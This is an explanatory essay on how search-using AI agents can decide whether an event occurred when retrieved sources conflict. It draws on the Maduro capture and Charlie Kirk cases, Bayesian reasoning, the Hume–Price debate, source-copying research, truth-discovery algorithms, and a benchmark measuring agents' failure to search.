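# How search-using AI agents should decide whether an event happened when their sources disagree

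## How retrieved pages come to disagree about an event

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the pages it finds, and decides whether to search again or answer. The large commercial chatbots can all work this way, and a growing number of people ask them about the news. Some of these are occurrence questions, meaning questions about whether an event happened rather than when, how or why. Examples include whether a minister resigned, whether anyone attacked an embassy, and whether a singer is dead. The model cannot have learned of a recent event in training, so it has to rely on web pages, which quite often contradict each other about whether the event happened. The agent then has to decide which pages to believe or conclude that they do not settle the matter.

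The capture of Nicolás Maduro is a convenient example because the truth is not in doubt, yet the web is full of contradictions about it. On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas, seized Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and his wife Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York. Fortune (2026) reported the strike the same day, after President Trump announced it on social media. *Justice Department Unseals Superseding Indictment in Maduro Case* (Arroyo, 2026) described the drug and weapons charges that prosecutors made public within hours of the raid. A judge has since set the trial for June 2027, according to Associated Press' *June 1 trial date set for Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026). The latest step, reported in El Imparcial's *Venezuela* (2026), is a hearing on 17 December, with Maduro seeking immunity. Even his own lawyers, who object to the raid, do not deny that it took place.

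Fact-checkers also treat the capture as settled, but a hasty reader could miss this because many of their pages carry the word "False". EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from a network of European public broadcasters, rates a set of viral photographs "False" and confirms the capture in the same text. Wang states both findings in the headline *Viral Image of Maduro’s Arrest Is AI-Generated, Capture Is Real*.

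Other pages are simply wrong. A blog post styled as a fact-check, usatrendsz's *Did the US Capture Venezuela Leader Nicolás Maduro?* (2026), says that Maduro "has NOT been captured". msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News*, posted the day after the raid, calls the raid a "fictional event", and The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* calls it a "fabricated scenario". Both summarize an article in the magazine Wired, whose staff had asked several chatbots about the raid a few hours after it happened and found that some denied it. A fourth page, from AI-Radar, seems to draw on the same article, but it describes a dispute between the New York Times and ChatGPT and attributes ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, to Meta.

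An agent's retrieved pool is all the pages it has fetched for one question. The pages above would give it court reporting, a news report from the day, "False" verdicts that concern only photographs, and flat denials. The agent receives all of these as much the same kind of text.

### From the question to the pool

Suppose a user asks whether US forces captured Maduro. If the agent searches, it sends a query of a few words to a search engine, which returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. The agent opens some of the pages, and their contents go into the model's context, the text it works from as it writes. The agent may then write a narrower query and add the new pages to the context, continuing until it has enough for an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

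The agent's own queries partly determine which pages it retrieves. A query containing the word "fake" will tend to bring up fact-checks of photographs, whereas a query about a trial date will bring up court reports that leave little room for doubt. It also matters how much of each page the agent reads. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of contradictory search results, gives the example of the query "When did Toyota first come?". The search engine's extracts contained the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look incompatible, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different parts of the company's history, such as its separate divisions and its first car releases. For their experiments, the researchers therefore took longer passages from the full pages. An agent could make a similar mistake with *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood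 of fake pictures and videos* (Dirga, 2026), which states the claim under examination as "Images and videos show Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's arrest" and gives the verdict "False". An agent that read only those two lines could take them for a denial of the arrest, which the article goes on to report as fact.

The model also draws on its memory, the facts it absorbed in training and can reproduce without a search. Its training data contains little or nothing from after a date called its knowledge cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT Wired tried had a cutoff in September 2024, more than a year before the raid. In that model's memory, Maduro still governs Venezuela.

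Retrieved pages can contradict one another, or they can contradict what the model learned in training, even when they all agree. When pages conflict with one another, the agent has to compare who wrote each one, when, and with what access to the event. When recent pages conflict with the model's memory, the agent mostly has to compare dates. Training data that ends in September 2024 can make a raid in January 2026 seem likely or unlikely beforehand, but it contains no reports of the raid itself. For an event well before the cutoff, the model's memory may rest on many good sources, and a page that contradicts it may be unreliable.

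The two kinds of conflict can also reinforce each other. The summaries of the Wired article read as if language models wrote them. The most likely explanation of their error is that a model with a cutoff before the raid read an article about chatbots denying that the raid had happened, and accepted their denials as correct. The msinformationtech post, whether written by a human or a machine, even notes that one chatbot supported its account of the attack with 15 sources, including The Guardian, yet still calls the attack hypothetical. If this explanation is right, a conflict between one model's memory and a page it read has created a conflict among pages for every agent that searches afterwards. An agent with a similarly old cutoff may then wrongly count the false page's agreement with its memory as support, when both reflect the same lack of information.

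### The causes of disagreement

Cattan and colleagues offer the most systematic classification of conflicts among search results. They gathered 458 queries with about nine results each. Two annotators labelled every set of results independently and then reconciled their labels, and a third reviewed the outcome. They found no conflict in 161 cases and different but compatible answers in another 115. The other 182 had incompatible answers, 115 because of conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 because of outdated pages, and 5 because of misinformation. Cattan and colleagues also recommend a response for each label. They advise summarizing the debate neutrally when opinions or findings conflict, preferring recent pages when others are outdated, and disregarding the bad source when there is misinformation.

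These proportions do not represent the web as a whole, as Cattan and colleagues warn, because they chose queries that were likely to produce conflict. Their printed examples ask questions such as how many countries recognise same-sex marriage or whether fasting is good for diabetics, not whether an event occurred. The scheme applies in part to occurrence questions, but a neutral summary of both sides, which is right for the fasting question, would be a bad answer to whether US forces captured Maduro. Such a summary may be the right answer for some remote historical event on which scholars have never agreed. Dividing the causes of disagreement more finely helps with occurrence questions, because each cause requires a different check.

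Pages often disagree because some appeared before the event and others after it, and each was right at the time. *Video Trump shared on Truth Social doesn’t show Venezuela’s Maduro ‘publicly surrendered’* (Briceño, 2025) appeared on 3 December 2025, and Maduro was in US custody a month later. That did not make the article wrong, and an agent can tell from its date that it came before the capture. *It is false that Nicolás Maduro was arrested by the US government*, a page on the Brazilian fact-checking site Boatos.org, is harder to place because it has no date. It says that Maduro remains in power, and its wording suggests that it was written before the raid, in response to a rumour circulating at the time. The usatrendsz post, however, was probably wrong from the start, because it lists "US Delta Force military" and "Maduro and wife" among the searches then trending, and these are details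 of the actual raid.

A hoax is a false report that someone made on purpose. The rumour that Boatos.org examined came with an AI-generated video of Maduro's supposed arrest, at a time when, it seems, no arrest had taken place. Exposing the video removed the only evidence that the rumour offered. Fakes kept appearing after the raid, when the capture they depicted was real. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, traced a picture of Maduro between two soldiers to a man who wrote that he had created it with AI and that it "went viral worldwide". Exposing that picture did not weaken the case for the capture, which had never rested on it. Satire can mislead in the same way as a hoax once someone reposts it without the label that marked it as a joke, even though the original writer didn't mean to fool anyone.

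Honest publishers also make mistakes and withdraw them, but copies of the first version can remain. *Cuidado con esta imagen de Maduro detenido con un pijama blanco* (2026), from the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, recounts that several outlets ran a photograph of Maduro under arrest in white pyjamas, then replaced it after Trump posted a picture of him in a grey tracksuit. Copies saved or reposted before the replacement would still show the pyjamas. The same can happen when a newsroom withdraws a report of a death or a resignation.

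Sometimes one page reports an accusation and another reports a denial by someone with a stake in the answer. Law360's *Maduro Decries 'False Testimony,' Denies Torture Charges* reports that US prosecutors accuse Maduro and his wife of a 25-year course of brutality against political rivals, and that the couple pleaded not guilty to torture charges. Unlike the disagreement over the raid, this one is about whether certain acts took place. The plea is weak evidence, since a defendant might well plead not guilty whether or not the acts took place. The prosecutors also have a stake in the answer.

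Two events can also be mistaken for one. After the raid, somebody posted a video of a large crowd as proof that Caracas was rallying for Maduro, but the German broadcaster DW established that the demonstration took place in 2025. Others posted footage of a crowd as proof that millions were celebrating his fall. PolitiFact found that this footage came from the 2024 protests against the official election result, and the streets were largely quiet after the raid. Both crowds were real, so a check for fakery would have passed them. The agent needs to compare the date and place of the event on each page. It can also mistake one event for two when pages give it different names. EBU Spotlight calls the raid "Operation Southern Spear", but that was the name of the wider US campaign that began in 2025, and the raid itself was called Operation Absolute Resolve.

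Finally, the pages may agree that the event happened but disagree about its cause, who was responsible or what to call it. The Trump administration described the raid as a law-enforcement action with military support, while Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, called it a kidnapping. An agent scanning for contradictions would find them here, but both descriptions imply that US forces took Maduro away. Similarly, when two governments blame each other for an explosion, their statements conflict about who caused it but together are decent evidence that it happened. Whether the raid was an invasion is harder to settle, because the answer depends partly on what the user means by the word. The agent can avoid much of this trouble by writing down, before it compares any pages, exactly what is supposed to have happened, to whom, where and by what date.

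### What is peculiar to occurrence questions

When pages disagree about a date or a death toll, an agent's answer may be wrong but still close. An agent deciding whether an event happened can answer only yes, no or undecided, and because no answer lies between yes and no, a wrong yes or no is completely wrong. The event either happened or it did not, so "undecided" describes the state of the agent's evidence, which another search might change.

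The evidence is also lopsided, because journalists write about things that happen. Nobody publishes a daily notice that the president of Venezuela is still free, and the Boatos.org page exists only because a rumour was circulating and readers had asked about it. A real event of any size soon produces reports, hearings and reactions, whereas an event that never happened usually produces nothing, or a few pages from people who believed it and perhaps one from somebody who checked. An agent therefore cannot decide by counting the pages on each side, since a small false rumour may also produce three pages for the event and none against it.

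The user's question can also assume that an event happened, as "Why did the finance minister resign?" does. If the agent searches for reasons for the resignation, its query favors pages that share the assumption, and it may collect a lot of speculation about something that never happened. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes how AI systems responded to false stories spread by foreign states, in a test the US broadcaster's journalists carried out with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The chatbots mostly challenged the stories. The AI summaries at the top of search results did less well, but still challenged them more often than not.

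That is encouraging, but it covers only false stories. Agents can also reject a true premise, as some chatbots did when Wired asked them about the raid. An agent that dismissed every startling premise would score very well on a test made up of falsehoods, but it would have been wrong about Venezuela on the morning of 3 January. It is safer for an agent to run a separate search to establish whether the event happened before turning to the user's question.

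## How to combine conflicting reports: the probability theory

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new report should change someone's confidence that an event happened. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 1 to 999 mean one chance in a thousand:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds before the report express the prior, which is how probable the event seemed before the agent considered any retrieved page. The likelihood ratio is the strength of the report. It equals how often the source reports such an event when one has happened, divided by how often it reports one when none has.

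As an invented example, a user asks whether a particular road bridge collapsed yesterday, and the prior odds are 1 to 999. The agent checks a local news site that would report 90% of real collapses and has a 1% chance of reporting a collapse when the bridge is standing. The site reports a collapse. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so the odds become 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%. The probability is low, even though the site rarely raises a false alarm, because standing bridges vastly outnumber collapsed ones. In a million such cases, 1,000 bridges collapse and the site reports 900 of them, but it also reports collapses for 9,990 of the 999,000 bridges still standing.

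Now a second site with the same rates also reports the collapse. If its staff checked for themselves, the two reports are independent, meaning that, given whether the bridge fell, one report doesn't change the probability of the other. The agent can then multiply by 90 again, which gives odds of 8,100 to 999 and a probability of about 89%. If the second site copies whatever the first one prints, then once the first site has reported the collapse, the second will report it too, whether or not the bridge fell. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 8%.

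Contradictory reports go into the same multiplication. Say the road authority announces that the bridge is open, and that it would do so in 80% of cases where a rumour is false but only 2% of cases where the bridge really is down. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.8, or 1/40. (Silence from a source that would normally have covered the event works in the same way.)

| What the agent has found | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a collapse |
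|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.1% |
| One report | 90 | 8% |
| One report and a copy of it | 90 | 8% |
| Two independent reports | 8,100 | 89% |
| Two independent reports and the authority's denial | 202.5 | 17% |

Whether 89% is enough for a plain "yes" depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The figure also depends heavily on the rate of false reports. If that rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, a single report would raise the probability to 47% instead of 8%. The share of real collapses that a site reports matters less. If a site caught only half of them, the 8% would fall only to about 5%. Nobody has measured these rates for most websites, so an agent can rarely use real figures in the calculation. The rule is still useful because it shows what the agent should try to learn about a page, above all how likely the page was to appear if nothing had happened.

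### How searching inflates support

In the bridge example, the agent chose a site and then read what it had published. A search instead selects pages by their content, and the query favors pages that state the claim.

Suppose there are 500 news sites, all independent and all with the rates above. If the bridge is standing, about five of them will still report a collapse, and there is an 88% chance that at least three will. A search for "bridge collapse" puts those pages at the top. An agent that opens three of them and treats each as a fresh report multiplies the odds by 90 three times and arrives at a probability of 99.9%. But it was almost certain to find three such pages if the bridge had fallen and 88% likely to find them if it had not, so the likelihood ratio for the three pages together is about 1.14, which raises the probability only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

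Real false reports tend to come in clusters from one rumour rather than as five separate mistakes, so this example is simplified, but the agent would make the same error. It can learn little from the number of affirming pages unless it also knows how many it would have found if the claim were false. One remedy is to decide before searching which sources would be bound to cover the event, such as the local newspaper and the road authority, and then to read those whatever they contain. Their reports have something like the likelihood ratios in the table. Searching for only the name of the bridge also makes the results favour pages that affirm the collapse less strongly.

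### Hume, Price and improbable events

The low prior accounted for much of the result in the bridge example. Eighteenth-century philosophers argued about whether an event's improbability should count so heavily against a report of it.

The sceptical side of the argument comes from Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. When someone tells Hume that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it would be more surprising for the event to have happened or for the testimony to be false, and he resolves to "always reject the greater miracle". Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, tries the same rule on events that are merely improbable, and it works for a yes-or-no medical test. If a condition affects one person in a million and a test is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not the patient is ill, about a thousand healthy people will test positive for every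 ill person who does. A patient who tests positive is more likely to be ill than healthy only if the illness is more common than test errors, which is what Hume's rule requires.

Richard Price, who published Bayes' essay on probability after Bayes died, thought that Hume's rule would lead people to reject reports they rightly believe. Earman reprints Price's reply, from the 1768 edition, in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price observed that newspapers mostly print uncommon facts, such as a man living into his hundredth year or a woman giving birth to triplets. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and carries nine such reports. Someone who rejected all nine because the events were less likely than a newspaper error would be treating the paper as if it were never right. A lottery is a clearer example, because the odds against any particular number are enormous, yet we believe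 an ordinary report of which number came up.

Bayes' rule shows why we can believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number, even though that number was very unlikely to win. Suppose the lottery has 10,000 tickets and the newspaper is right two times in three. If number 1500 won, the chance that the paper prints 1500 is 2/3. If another number won, the paper would have to make an error and pick 1500 from the 9,999 wrong numbers, a chance of about 1 in 30,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20,000. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 gives odds of 2 to 1 that 1500 won, a probability of 2/3, which matches the newspaper's general reliability. The number's improbability cancels out because a mistaken report was just as unlikely to name that particular number.

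Price took this reasoning too far. He also considered a witness who is right ten times for every time he is wrong, and who reports that a person succeeded at something with odds of a hundred to one against it. Price held that the odds of success are then ten to one. But success is a yes-or-no matter, so the witness can be wrong in only one way. If he is equally likely to err whether the person succeeded or failed, the odds of success are 10 × 1/100, or one to ten. Millican attributes the error to an assumption Price shared with Hume, that testimony of a given kind is equally reliable whatever it reports. He constructs a draw with four outcomes, each much rarer than the last, and a newspaper whose errors are spread evenly across the wrong outcomes. The newspaper is equally accurate whatever the result, yet its reports of the most common outcome are nearly always true and its reports of the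 rarest are nearly always false.

Price has a defence, because he sometimes means the paper's record on facts as improbable as the one in question. That record already reflects the prior. If 95% of a site's past reports of celebrity deaths proved correct, an agent should not lower that figure on the grounds that any one celebrity is unlikely to die on a given day, since doing so would count the improbability twice.

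Hume's argument implies that the prior should reflect how often events of that kind happen, and that the agent must not skip it because a page is confidently worded. Price's implies that the prior and the false-report rate must be equally specific. An agent that starts from the tiny probability that this bridge collapsed on this Tuesday must set it against the chance of a false report about this bridge on this Tuesday, which is far lower than the share of the site's stories that contain a mistake. The 1% in the bridge example would be a terrible record, because the site would falsely report the collapse of a single bridge about once every hundred days.

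Price also saw that a surprising detail should count against a report when somebody has a reason to invent it. He wrote that we would believe that number 1500 was the first drawn but hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely, because a person who wanted to cause a stir would choose number 1. Similarly, if some people have bet on a number, a man who knows of the bet and reports that the number came up is not easily believed, while a passing stranger is. The false-report rate is higher for such claims, and deaths of famous people are an obvious example today.

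Both considerations applied to Maduro's capture. Foreign troops hardly ever seize a sitting president, and a misleading video was already circulating before the raid, so an anonymous post about his capture was weak evidence. But his lawyers would be very unlikely to object to a raid that never took place, so their objections have an enormous likelihood ratio, enough to overcome almost any prior except zero. If an agent assigns the capture zero probability because its training data contains no such event, no evidence can raise that probability.

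### Many reports of the same evidence

In the bridge example, the probability that the event happened was 89% if the two reports were independent but only 8% if one was a copy of the other. An agent may be unable to tell which is the case, and Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method can tell from the reports alone. The title refers to the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if, however it is worded, it would tell someone who already has the other reports nothing more about the matter in question.

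In the proof, an event has even prior odds, and two reports, each right with probability *p*, both say it happened. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability of the event is *p*. If they are independent, it is *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). For *p* = 0.7, the probabilities are 70% and about 84.5%. The reports look identical in the two cases, so any rule based only on the reports must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be off by at least 7 percentage points in at least one of them. To do better, the agent needs to know where the reports came from.

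Several reports that derive from one source can still be worth more than a single report. Ten journalists who read the same police statement may each notice something the others missed, and their misreadings tend to cancel out, but any error in the statement itself remains. Bara models this with bell-curve errors and finds that *m* such reports are worth *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent ones, where ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source. If ρ is a third, even a thousand reports are worth no more than three independent ones.

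Bara then tested the idea with a small language model that read short memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue. With one reading of one memo, a 95% interval around the estimate contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, pooled as if they were independent, the interval became so narrow that it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. When each of 16 readings had its own memo, the same pooling was as well calibrated as a method that was given the origin of every report. The number of memos mattered far more than the number of agents reading them. Estimating revenue differs from deciding whether a bridge fell, but the proof covers yes-or-no questions, and the same multiplication goes wrong in both tasks.

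The readings of one memo also shared errors of their own, with a correlation of about 0.72. With this and the experiment's other estimates, Bara's formula gives any number of readings of one memo a value of only about 1.2 independent reports. A shared misreading can do similar damage even when the documents are separate. *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining*, a study of software that extracts facts from biology papers, describes a program that found the same interaction between two enzymes in ten publications. All ten extractions were wrong because the papers described a statistical association and the program took "association" to mean physical binding. An agent that passes ten pages to ten copies of one model runs the same risk.

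Comparing the wording of reports does not reliably show how many underlying sources they have. In another of Bara's experiments, software grouped reports by similarity to remove duplicates. Changing how the reports were written altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources altered it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

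Even when reports are independent, the agent needs to know its sources' error rates. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews methods that database researchers have developed to try to infer these rates from the reports themselves. The input is a table with a row for each question and a column for each source, where each cell contains the source's claim, if it made one. A source that makes many true claims is probably reliable, and a claim that reliable sources make is probably true. Since the estimates of reliability and truth depend on each other, the algorithm guesses one, uses it to compute the other, and alternates until both stabilize.

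TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu proposed in 2008, is the classic example. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison, describes its steps. Every source begins with a trust value between 0 and 1. For each claim, the algorithm multiplies the chances that each supporting source is wrong. If three sources with a trust value of 0.8 support a claim, the chance that it is false is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The algorithm then raises the confidence scores of claims that resemble other well-supported claims, so "J. Smith" supports "John Smith". Each source's new trust value is the average confidence score of its claims, and the cycle repeats until the trust values hardly change.

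TruthFinder multiplies the probabilities that each source supporting a claim is wrong, so ten sources that are each right only half the time give the claim 99.9% confidence. The product leaves out sources that made a different claim. TruthFinder scales down the scores to correct for overconfidence, but by the same factor for all sources, whether they are copies or not.

A single trust value also mixes up two failings, missing real events and reporting false ones. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) gives each source a separate rate for each failing, because a source can be prone to one and not the other. The likelihood ratio uses the same two rates. An official gazette might report only 30% of resignations, but report a false one only 0.1% of the time when nobody has resigned, which gives a ratio of 300. A gossip account that reports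 95% of resignations, but also reports a false one 20% of the time when nobody has resigned, has a ratio below 5.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) argued in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that shared mistakes are evidence of copying. Two sources that don't copy each other will often agree on the truth, because there is only one true answer, but they will seldom make the same mistake. In one of the paper's examples, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five, but the fourth and fifth mostly copy the third, which has several employers wrong, so a majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong.

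The algorithm first estimates, for every pair of sources, the probability that one copies the other. With the settings from the main test (a 20% error rate, 100 possible wrong answers, and copiers that copy 80% of their entries), each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. The algorithm then counts votes, giving less weight to any source that probably copied one it has already counted. It provisionally treats the winning answers as true and uses them to recompute which sources share errors. In the example, the first two sources agree on three researchers, so the algorithm initially puts the probability of copying between them at 0.87. That probability falls to 0.18 once the algorithm has worked out that all three shared answers are probably correct. The other three sources still look like copies, and four of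 the five employers come out right. Also weighting votes by each source's estimated accuracy corrects the fifth.

Dong and colleagues tried this on 877 online bookstores that disagreed about who wrote 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. Majority voting was right for 71 books and TruthFinder for 83. Copy detection alone was also right for 83, adding accuracy weighting raised this to 87, and also allowing for similar author lists raised it to 89. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) warns that comparisons with so few known answers can be biased, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. A vote among just the ten large bookstores that others seemed to copy most was right for only 58 books.

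All these methods choose among the answers the sources give, so if asked when a living actor died, they will pick a date. *Modeling truth existence in truth discovery* (Zhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) addresses such "no-truth questions", where none of the candidate answers is correct. Its model describes each source by how often it gives no answer, a correct answer or a false one. The model also starts with a score for whether a question has a true answer, based on how many sources answer it and how much they agree. If only a few sources give a date of death and the dates are all different, most likely there is no true date. On three real datasets, the model filtered out such questions and also estimated the sources' reliability more accurately, because it no longer counted any answers to those questions as correct. Of the methods here, it is the closest to one for deciding whether an event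 happened, because it allows the result that nothing happened.

### Where truth discovery fails

If most sources share an error, alternating between rating sources and rating claims can make the result worse. The algorithm rates those sources as reliable because they agree, which makes their false claim seem more probable and lowers the rating of the one source that got it right. Dong and colleagues saw this in simulations where four fifths of the sources were copiers. Methods that weighed accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple majority vote. Copy detection helps only if the copying leaves traces, such as other shared errors, and honest reporters who all believed the same mistaken official may have no other errors in common.

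On yes-or-no questions, the table of claims can't by itself show which group of sources is right. If yes and no start out equally likely, the claims are just as consistent with one group being 90% accurate as with it being 10% accurate and every correct answer being reversed. The algorithms break the tie by assuming that sources are right more often than wrong overall. This assumption is mild when there are 100 possible wrong answers. Dong and colleagues show that a majority vote among independent sources then favors the truth even if each source is wrong up to 99% of the time, because the errors are spread across many answers. With only one possible wrong answer, the sources must be wrong less than half the time.

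Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence of copying when only one wrong answer is possible. Dong and colleagues' model assumes more than one, but if one sets the number of wrong answers to one in their formula anyway, each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. Two sites that both report a false resignation may well have made the mistake independently. If they also misspell the minister's name in the same way, one has probably copied the other, or both have copied a third. An agent can therefore learn more about copying from incidental details of two pages than from their agreement that the event happened.

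A determined liar can exploit the method too. Dong and colleagues added falsifiers to a simulated set of 25 honest sources, only five of them independent. A thousand falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not overturn a single true value, but six were enough when they copied only half of their other entries and so looked independent. Four were enough when their leader was accurate about everything except the targeted value. A few websites that publish correct news for months and then plant one false story would be fairly similar to this last case.

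The greatest obstacle for a search agent is that it has no table showing what the same sources said about many other events. Dong and colleagues could compare bookstores because many of them listed the same books, though fewer than 1% of the pairs had ten or more in common. They also used only facts that do not change, such as who wrote a book. An agent asked about one bridge has perhaps nine pages on one event. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues note that very few observers can report anything at the start of a crisis, and there may be no earlier record for them or their claims. False reports also spread easily in breaking news. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) gives as examples a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second bankruptcy of United Airlines that never happened, both of which passed from source to source. Nine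 pages about either story would not have been enough to estimate any source's reliability. The agent would have needed to know something about the publishers already, or to trace the story back to whoever reported it first.

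## When the agent does not search, or does not believe what it finds

An agent can go wrong before it tries to trace a story back to whoever reported it first. It may answer from memory without searching, or it may search and dismiss the pages it finds because the event seems too unlikely. Users can't easily tell which has happened, since in both cases the chatbot denies a widely reported event. An agent that never searched needs a better rule for when to search. More searching may not help an agent that dismissed good reports, because it might well have dismissed the additional ones too.

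### The raid on Caracas

Wired put its question to the chatbots within hours of the raid on 3 January 2026, when accurate reports were already online. According to CJR, ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen", and Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that neither credible reporting nor official records supported the premise of the question and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Both replies also suggested reasons the user might be mistaken, such as sensational headlines or misinformation. Marcus, who heard about the test that morning from Wired's executive editor, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

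Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff and called the denials "expected behavior". The Tow Center, the journalism research group at Columbia University that wrote the CJR article, disagreed. Its researchers gave ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was presumably the same both times. The Tow Center attributed the difference to whether the software ran a search. Searching uses computing power and takes time, so chatbots do not search for every question. An automatic routing step decides whether to search based on the question and its context, using rules that the companies do not disclose. The Tow Center concluded that this step had wrongly relied on the model's memory, and called the result a product defect.

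The Tow Center's explanation is the better of the two, although one repeated question can't establish it. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from Wired, found that it no longer made the error, and inferred that OpenAI had patched this particular story. If he was right, the correct answer on 5 January is weak evidence of how the routing step would handle another unexpected event. There was also far more coverage to find by then. Republic World (2026) tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok at about the same time, and most of them gave accurate answers. The two explanations are compatible, since the cutoff explains the model's default answer and the missing search would explain why nothing corrected it.

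Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it, which could have led to an answer from stale data. It is unclear from his account what triggered the flag. If it was the question's startling content, the system put less effort into checking the kind of claim for which its memory was least useful. An attentive reader could tell from the phrase "As of late 2025" that Perplexity's answer might be out of date, but the rest of the reply implied that there was nothing to check.

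### The killing of Charlie Kirk

Four months earlier, on 10 September 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. Users of the social network X who saw videos of the shooting asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, about them. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* quotes a reply that called one "a meme video with edited effects" and said that Kirk was fine. In another reply, Grok noted that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still described it as a "meme". A missing search does not so easily explain that reply, because Grok had the confirmation and dismissed it.

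Grok later wrote that official statements had confirmed Kirk's death, according to Futurism, but the next morning it was again posting that he was "alive and active as of today". Engadget reports that Grok was acknowledging the death by that same morning. Both accounts can be right, because Grok answers many people at once and probably generates each reply separately, from a different question and a different handful of posts. CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after the killing in which Grok wrote that Kirk was alive, and others in which it wrote that reports of his death "remain conflicting". One of the denials that Futurism quotes ends with a promise to update if new information emerged, although the information confirming his death had emerged the day before.

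Perplexity also ran an automated account on X. On 11 September, the account told a user that "Charlie Kirk is still alive", according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). CBS News found that another post, since deleted, called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about the death was fabricated. The agent could have checked this by opening the White House website. Perplexity said that the account lacked improvements made to its other products, and took it down.

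The posts Grok was reading may have contributed to the trouble. Putterman (2026), in *Charlie Kirk’s assassination, one year later*, recalls that social media users and media personalities soon began claiming the shooting was staged. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that a chatbot works from how likely an event is and may pick up on doubts if enough of them are online. On a site full of edited clips, it is reasonable enough to guess for the first few minutes that a shocking video is a joke. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in detecting fakes, later examined several of the videos and found no sign of manipulation. But Grok did not need his analysis to accept that Kirk had died once officials had confirmed it.

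### Whether agents look when nobody tells them to

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, measured how often agents neglect to search, which news stories about chatbot errors can't show because they leave out the correct answers. From Wikidata, a public database, they took 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all later than the stated cutoffs of the models they tested. A language model then wrote two kinds of question about these events. For Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, the direct question is "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" Without mentioning Hoare, the indirect question asks for a few veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for an anthology. An agent that proposes him has failed to notice that he is dead.

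An agent might also leave Hoare out by luck, so the researchers put each indirect question to the model three times with search switched off, and kept it only if the model recommended the dead or departed person every time. If the model dropped the person once it could search, it had most likely learned of the death or departure. Eight models then answered up to 200 questions of each kind, at low and high reasoning effort, which is roughly how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Most used their makers' own search tools, and all eight also used a shared tool that logged every query. The results below are on deaths, for four of the models with the shared tool.

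| Model | Direct, high effort | Indirect, low effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 35.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

With the makers' own tools, which are closer to what users get, the median drop from direct to indirect questions about deaths was 40.5 percentage points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort.

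The logs show that the weaker results came mainly from not searching. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of the indirect death questions at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it ran at least two searches, it was right almost 80% of the time, close to the other models. Phukan and colleagues sorted every failure by whether any query could have revealed the change. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search or only searches about something else. Raising the effort cut such failures by 28.9 points on average and raised accuracy by 28.1, so nearly all of the improvement came from searching for the change. The shared set-up told the models the date and their own cutoff, and instructed them to search before answering anything that might have changed, but apparently they did not treat a request for a foreword as that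 sort of question.

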